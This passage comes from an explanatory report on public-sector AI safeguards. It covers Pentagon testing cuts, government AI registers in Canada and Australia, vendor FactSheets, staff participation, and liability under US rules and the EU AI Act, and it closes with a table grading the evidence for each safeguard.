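Outsiders can also see less than before. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes the department's decision to stop publishing its test reports. The Pentagon says cuts to the testing office will save money, while critics expect costly mistakes. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November, after President Trump ordered a rebranding of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, experts urged the department to share more about the renamed office. The old office had supplied such information.

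This evidence measures how much oversight the Pentagon can do. It does not show that more faulty weapons have reached the forces, and any such increase could take years to become apparent. The findings about the testing office also cover weapons in general, not just those that use AI. Researchers could eventually compare faults in programs that kept independent testing with faults in programs that lost it. But if the office kept the riskiest programs on its list, testing could misleadingly appear to be associated with more faults.

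A known fault may go unrepaired, as the histories of Patriot and the US target database show. The Gujarat trial of pollution auditors remains the best evidence that audits can reduce harm.

### Registers and impact assessments

A public register lists the AI systems a government uses, so that journalists, researchers and affected people can ask about them. Canada published its first federal register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyzed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the government's more than 200 departments and agencies, and found that 86 percent of the systems were for internal use.

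The register's entries cover each system's purpose, developer and data sources, though about a quarter don't specify the data. They rarely explain how staff learn to interpret the output or recognize failures, and some mention no risks or limitations. None of the fields described in the research covers error rates, complaints or who can switch a system off. One border agency tool helps flag high-risk travelers and goods using 28 banks of personal information. A traveler could learn from the register that the tool exists, but probably not how often it flags the wrong person.

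Australia requires most federal bodies to publish a statement about how they use AI. In November 2025, Pan, Gong and colleagues found statements for 101 bodies and confirmed that another 72 had none (*The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, 2026). The median statement was 498 words long and needed roughly a college education to read comfortably. More than 92 percent of the statements mentioned some form of monitoring, which shows that agencies know they are expected to monitor their systems, but not whether they do so.

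A register that omits errors also gives the public little to act on, unlike the emissions data that volunteers used in the Chinese complaints experiment.

*Impact assessments* take place before an agency uses a system. Since 2019, Canada has required federal agencies to assess how an automated decision system might affect people's rights and the fairness of decisions. US agencies must do a similar assessment for high-impact AI that covers data quality, costs and expected benefits. An employee who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it.

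The signature could help with the problem of many hands, because one named person has to answer for the decision. Vought tells agencies to let trained officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level" and encourages them to choose people accountable for the program's results. This shortens organizational distance. But a junior official who signs without control over the budget or the vendor could become a moral crumple zone. The reviewer also works for the agency and may be reluctant to obstruct a project its leaders want.

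Neither country appears to have published a comparison of error rates with and without these assessments, so their effect on harm is unknown.

### What vendors disclose about their own products

Many US cities and states ask vendors to describe their products on a standard form. The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments, created a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, performance and intended use. The FactSheet is meant to reduce the informational distance between vendor and buyer. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who worked for vendors or public agencies.

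The vendors were good at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score on this. But 22 got the lowest score for information about training data. In one of these, the vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one FactSheets gave no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure without giving a number. Another vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test.

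Vendors had understandable reasons to be vague. The coalition publishes many of the FactSheets in a searchable registry, where competitors can read them, and admitting a weakness could create legal trouble. Some vendors treated the form as advertising, and one hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. The coalition's review mainly checks that a FactSheet is complete rather than accurate.

A vague answer can still be useful if the buyer follows it up. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review. A city could then ask who the reviewers are and what they check. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using FactSheets to start such conversations, alongside tests or outside evaluations. These conversations require staff who know what to ask, and many cities don't have them.

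The study measured only what vendors wrote, and a vendor that left the performance question blank may still have an excellent product. But a buyer who relied only on these FactSheets would have no performance figure more than half the time. Requiring results on the city's own data before the final payment would probably do more than the FactSheets to reduce the effects of contractual distance.

### Giving staff and affected people a say

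Another safeguard shortens organizational distance by giving operators or affected people a formal part in the decision. Experts often recommend this. Hussein and colleagues found that advice to hospitals generally favored a committee that includes patients as well as clinicians, data scientists, and legal and ethical experts.

*Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation* (Schönfelder, Eberlein-Gonska and colleagues, 2026) proposes a European framework in which health workers help buy, introduce, monitor and evaluate AI. The framework draws on four workshops for people from hospitals, government, insurers, labor unions and other groups. Agreement among these groups makes the framework more likely to be acceptable, but it isn't evidence that the framework prevents errors. The paper's main example is a system that a hospital builds for itself.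 A committee examining a purchased product would also face the problem of getting information from the vendor.

In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of employee representatives to adopt a system that monitors staff behavior or performance. This right of co-determination is meant to protect employees. Representatives could use it to object to an AI scribe that records how quickly doctors work, but patients whom a sepsis score fails to flag have no equivalent right.

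Committee members may achieve little if they cannot stop a purchase, as Amsterdam's Participation Council and reviewers in several US cities found. These are isolated cases, but they suggest that researchers should record a committee's powers as well as its membership.

Even a committee with a veto can't block tools it doesn't know about. In *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people about AI in British public services. Some described council staff secretly putting sensitive case notes into ChatGPT.

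Almost nobody has measured the results of shared authority. A hospital group could do so by giving nurses and patients a veto over AI tools at a randomly chosen half of its hospitals. An outside team would then have to count harm at all of the hospitals, including harm caused by vetoing useful tools.

### Liability and contract terms

Liability is meant to reduce the authorizer's distance from consequences by raising the share of the losses they bear (*s* in the earlier inequality). It works only if an injured person has a realistic way to claim and the payment matters to whoever makes the decisions.

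US federal rules on high-impact AI require agencies to test a system before use, monitor it, train operators and give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". But the rules create no rights for the public, so anyone who wants to sue has to rely on some other law.

The rules also exclude some of the most relevant systems. They do not cover national security systems, including targeting software, or software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt was of the second kind, so a US agency could run a similar scheme without triggering any of these duties. Within an agency, the chief AI officer is supposed to promote AI and also decides whether to waive the safeguards, and these duties conflict if oversight requires independence.

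Public evidence of compliance is limited. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) examined about 20 agencies' plans for following the rules. Most agencies described a process for granting waivers, but none said it had approved one. The deadline for adopting the minimum practices was about six months away, so many agencies may not yet have needed a waiver.

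The European Union's AI Act places duties on *deployers*, the organizations that use a system. For high-risk uses, which include decisions about public benefits, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they have reason to think the system poses a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes.

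Companies that break these rules can face large fines, but each member state decides how far to fine its own public bodies. The Act may therefore do little to make a welfare agency bear the consequences of its errors. It's also too early to measure any effect. The deployer duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, so even on that schedule they would have been in force for only four months by early December 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions.

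A buyer can add obligations through the contract. The US rules encourage agencies to consider terms on monitoring and continuous improvement, but don't require them. Small buyers may struggle to get such terms. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described British councils as being "at the mercy of vendors to an extent", because vendors did not always act on councils' feedback in good time.

Liability can also fall on people other than those it is meant to influence, as it did when taxpayers paid for Robodebt. Nobody seems to have measured whether making AI deployers liable leads them to test more or cause less harm.

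### Grading the evidence

No safeguard in this table is graded "strong", which would require several good comparisons showing less harm in AI deployments. "Moderate" means someone has measured effects, or the detection or correction of errors, in real use. "Weak" means the evidence is mostly about compliance or comes from outside AI.

| Safeguard | Distance it could reduce | What people have measured | Effect on harm from AI | Strength of evidence |
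|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trials | Informational | Errors on local patients, without a common method | Not measured | Moderate for detecting errors |
| Randomized rollouts | Informational | Effects of particular systems, including one hospital trial | Measured for those systems, but not for the practice of holding rollouts | Moderate, from very few trials |
| Human review | Informational, if someone counts corrections | Accuracy in experiments; overrides in one county | Not measured | Moderate, with mixed results |
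| Appeals | Informational, if someone collects reversals | Reversals of individual decisions, with or without AI | Unknown for people who do not appeal | Moderate for individual cases; none for repairing systems |
| Independent testing and audits | Informational | Staffing and coverage at the Pentagon; less pollution in Gujarat | Not measured | Weak for AI |
| Registers and impact assessments | Informational | Whether agencies publish, and what they leave out | Not measured | Weak |
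| Vendors' self-reports | Informational, between vendor and buyer | Missing data and performance results | Not measured | Weak |
| Shared authority | Organizational | A few individual cases | Not measured | Almost none |
| Liability and contract terms | Distance from consequences; contractual | Agencies' plans for compliance | Not measured | Weak for US federal duties; none yet for the EU's |
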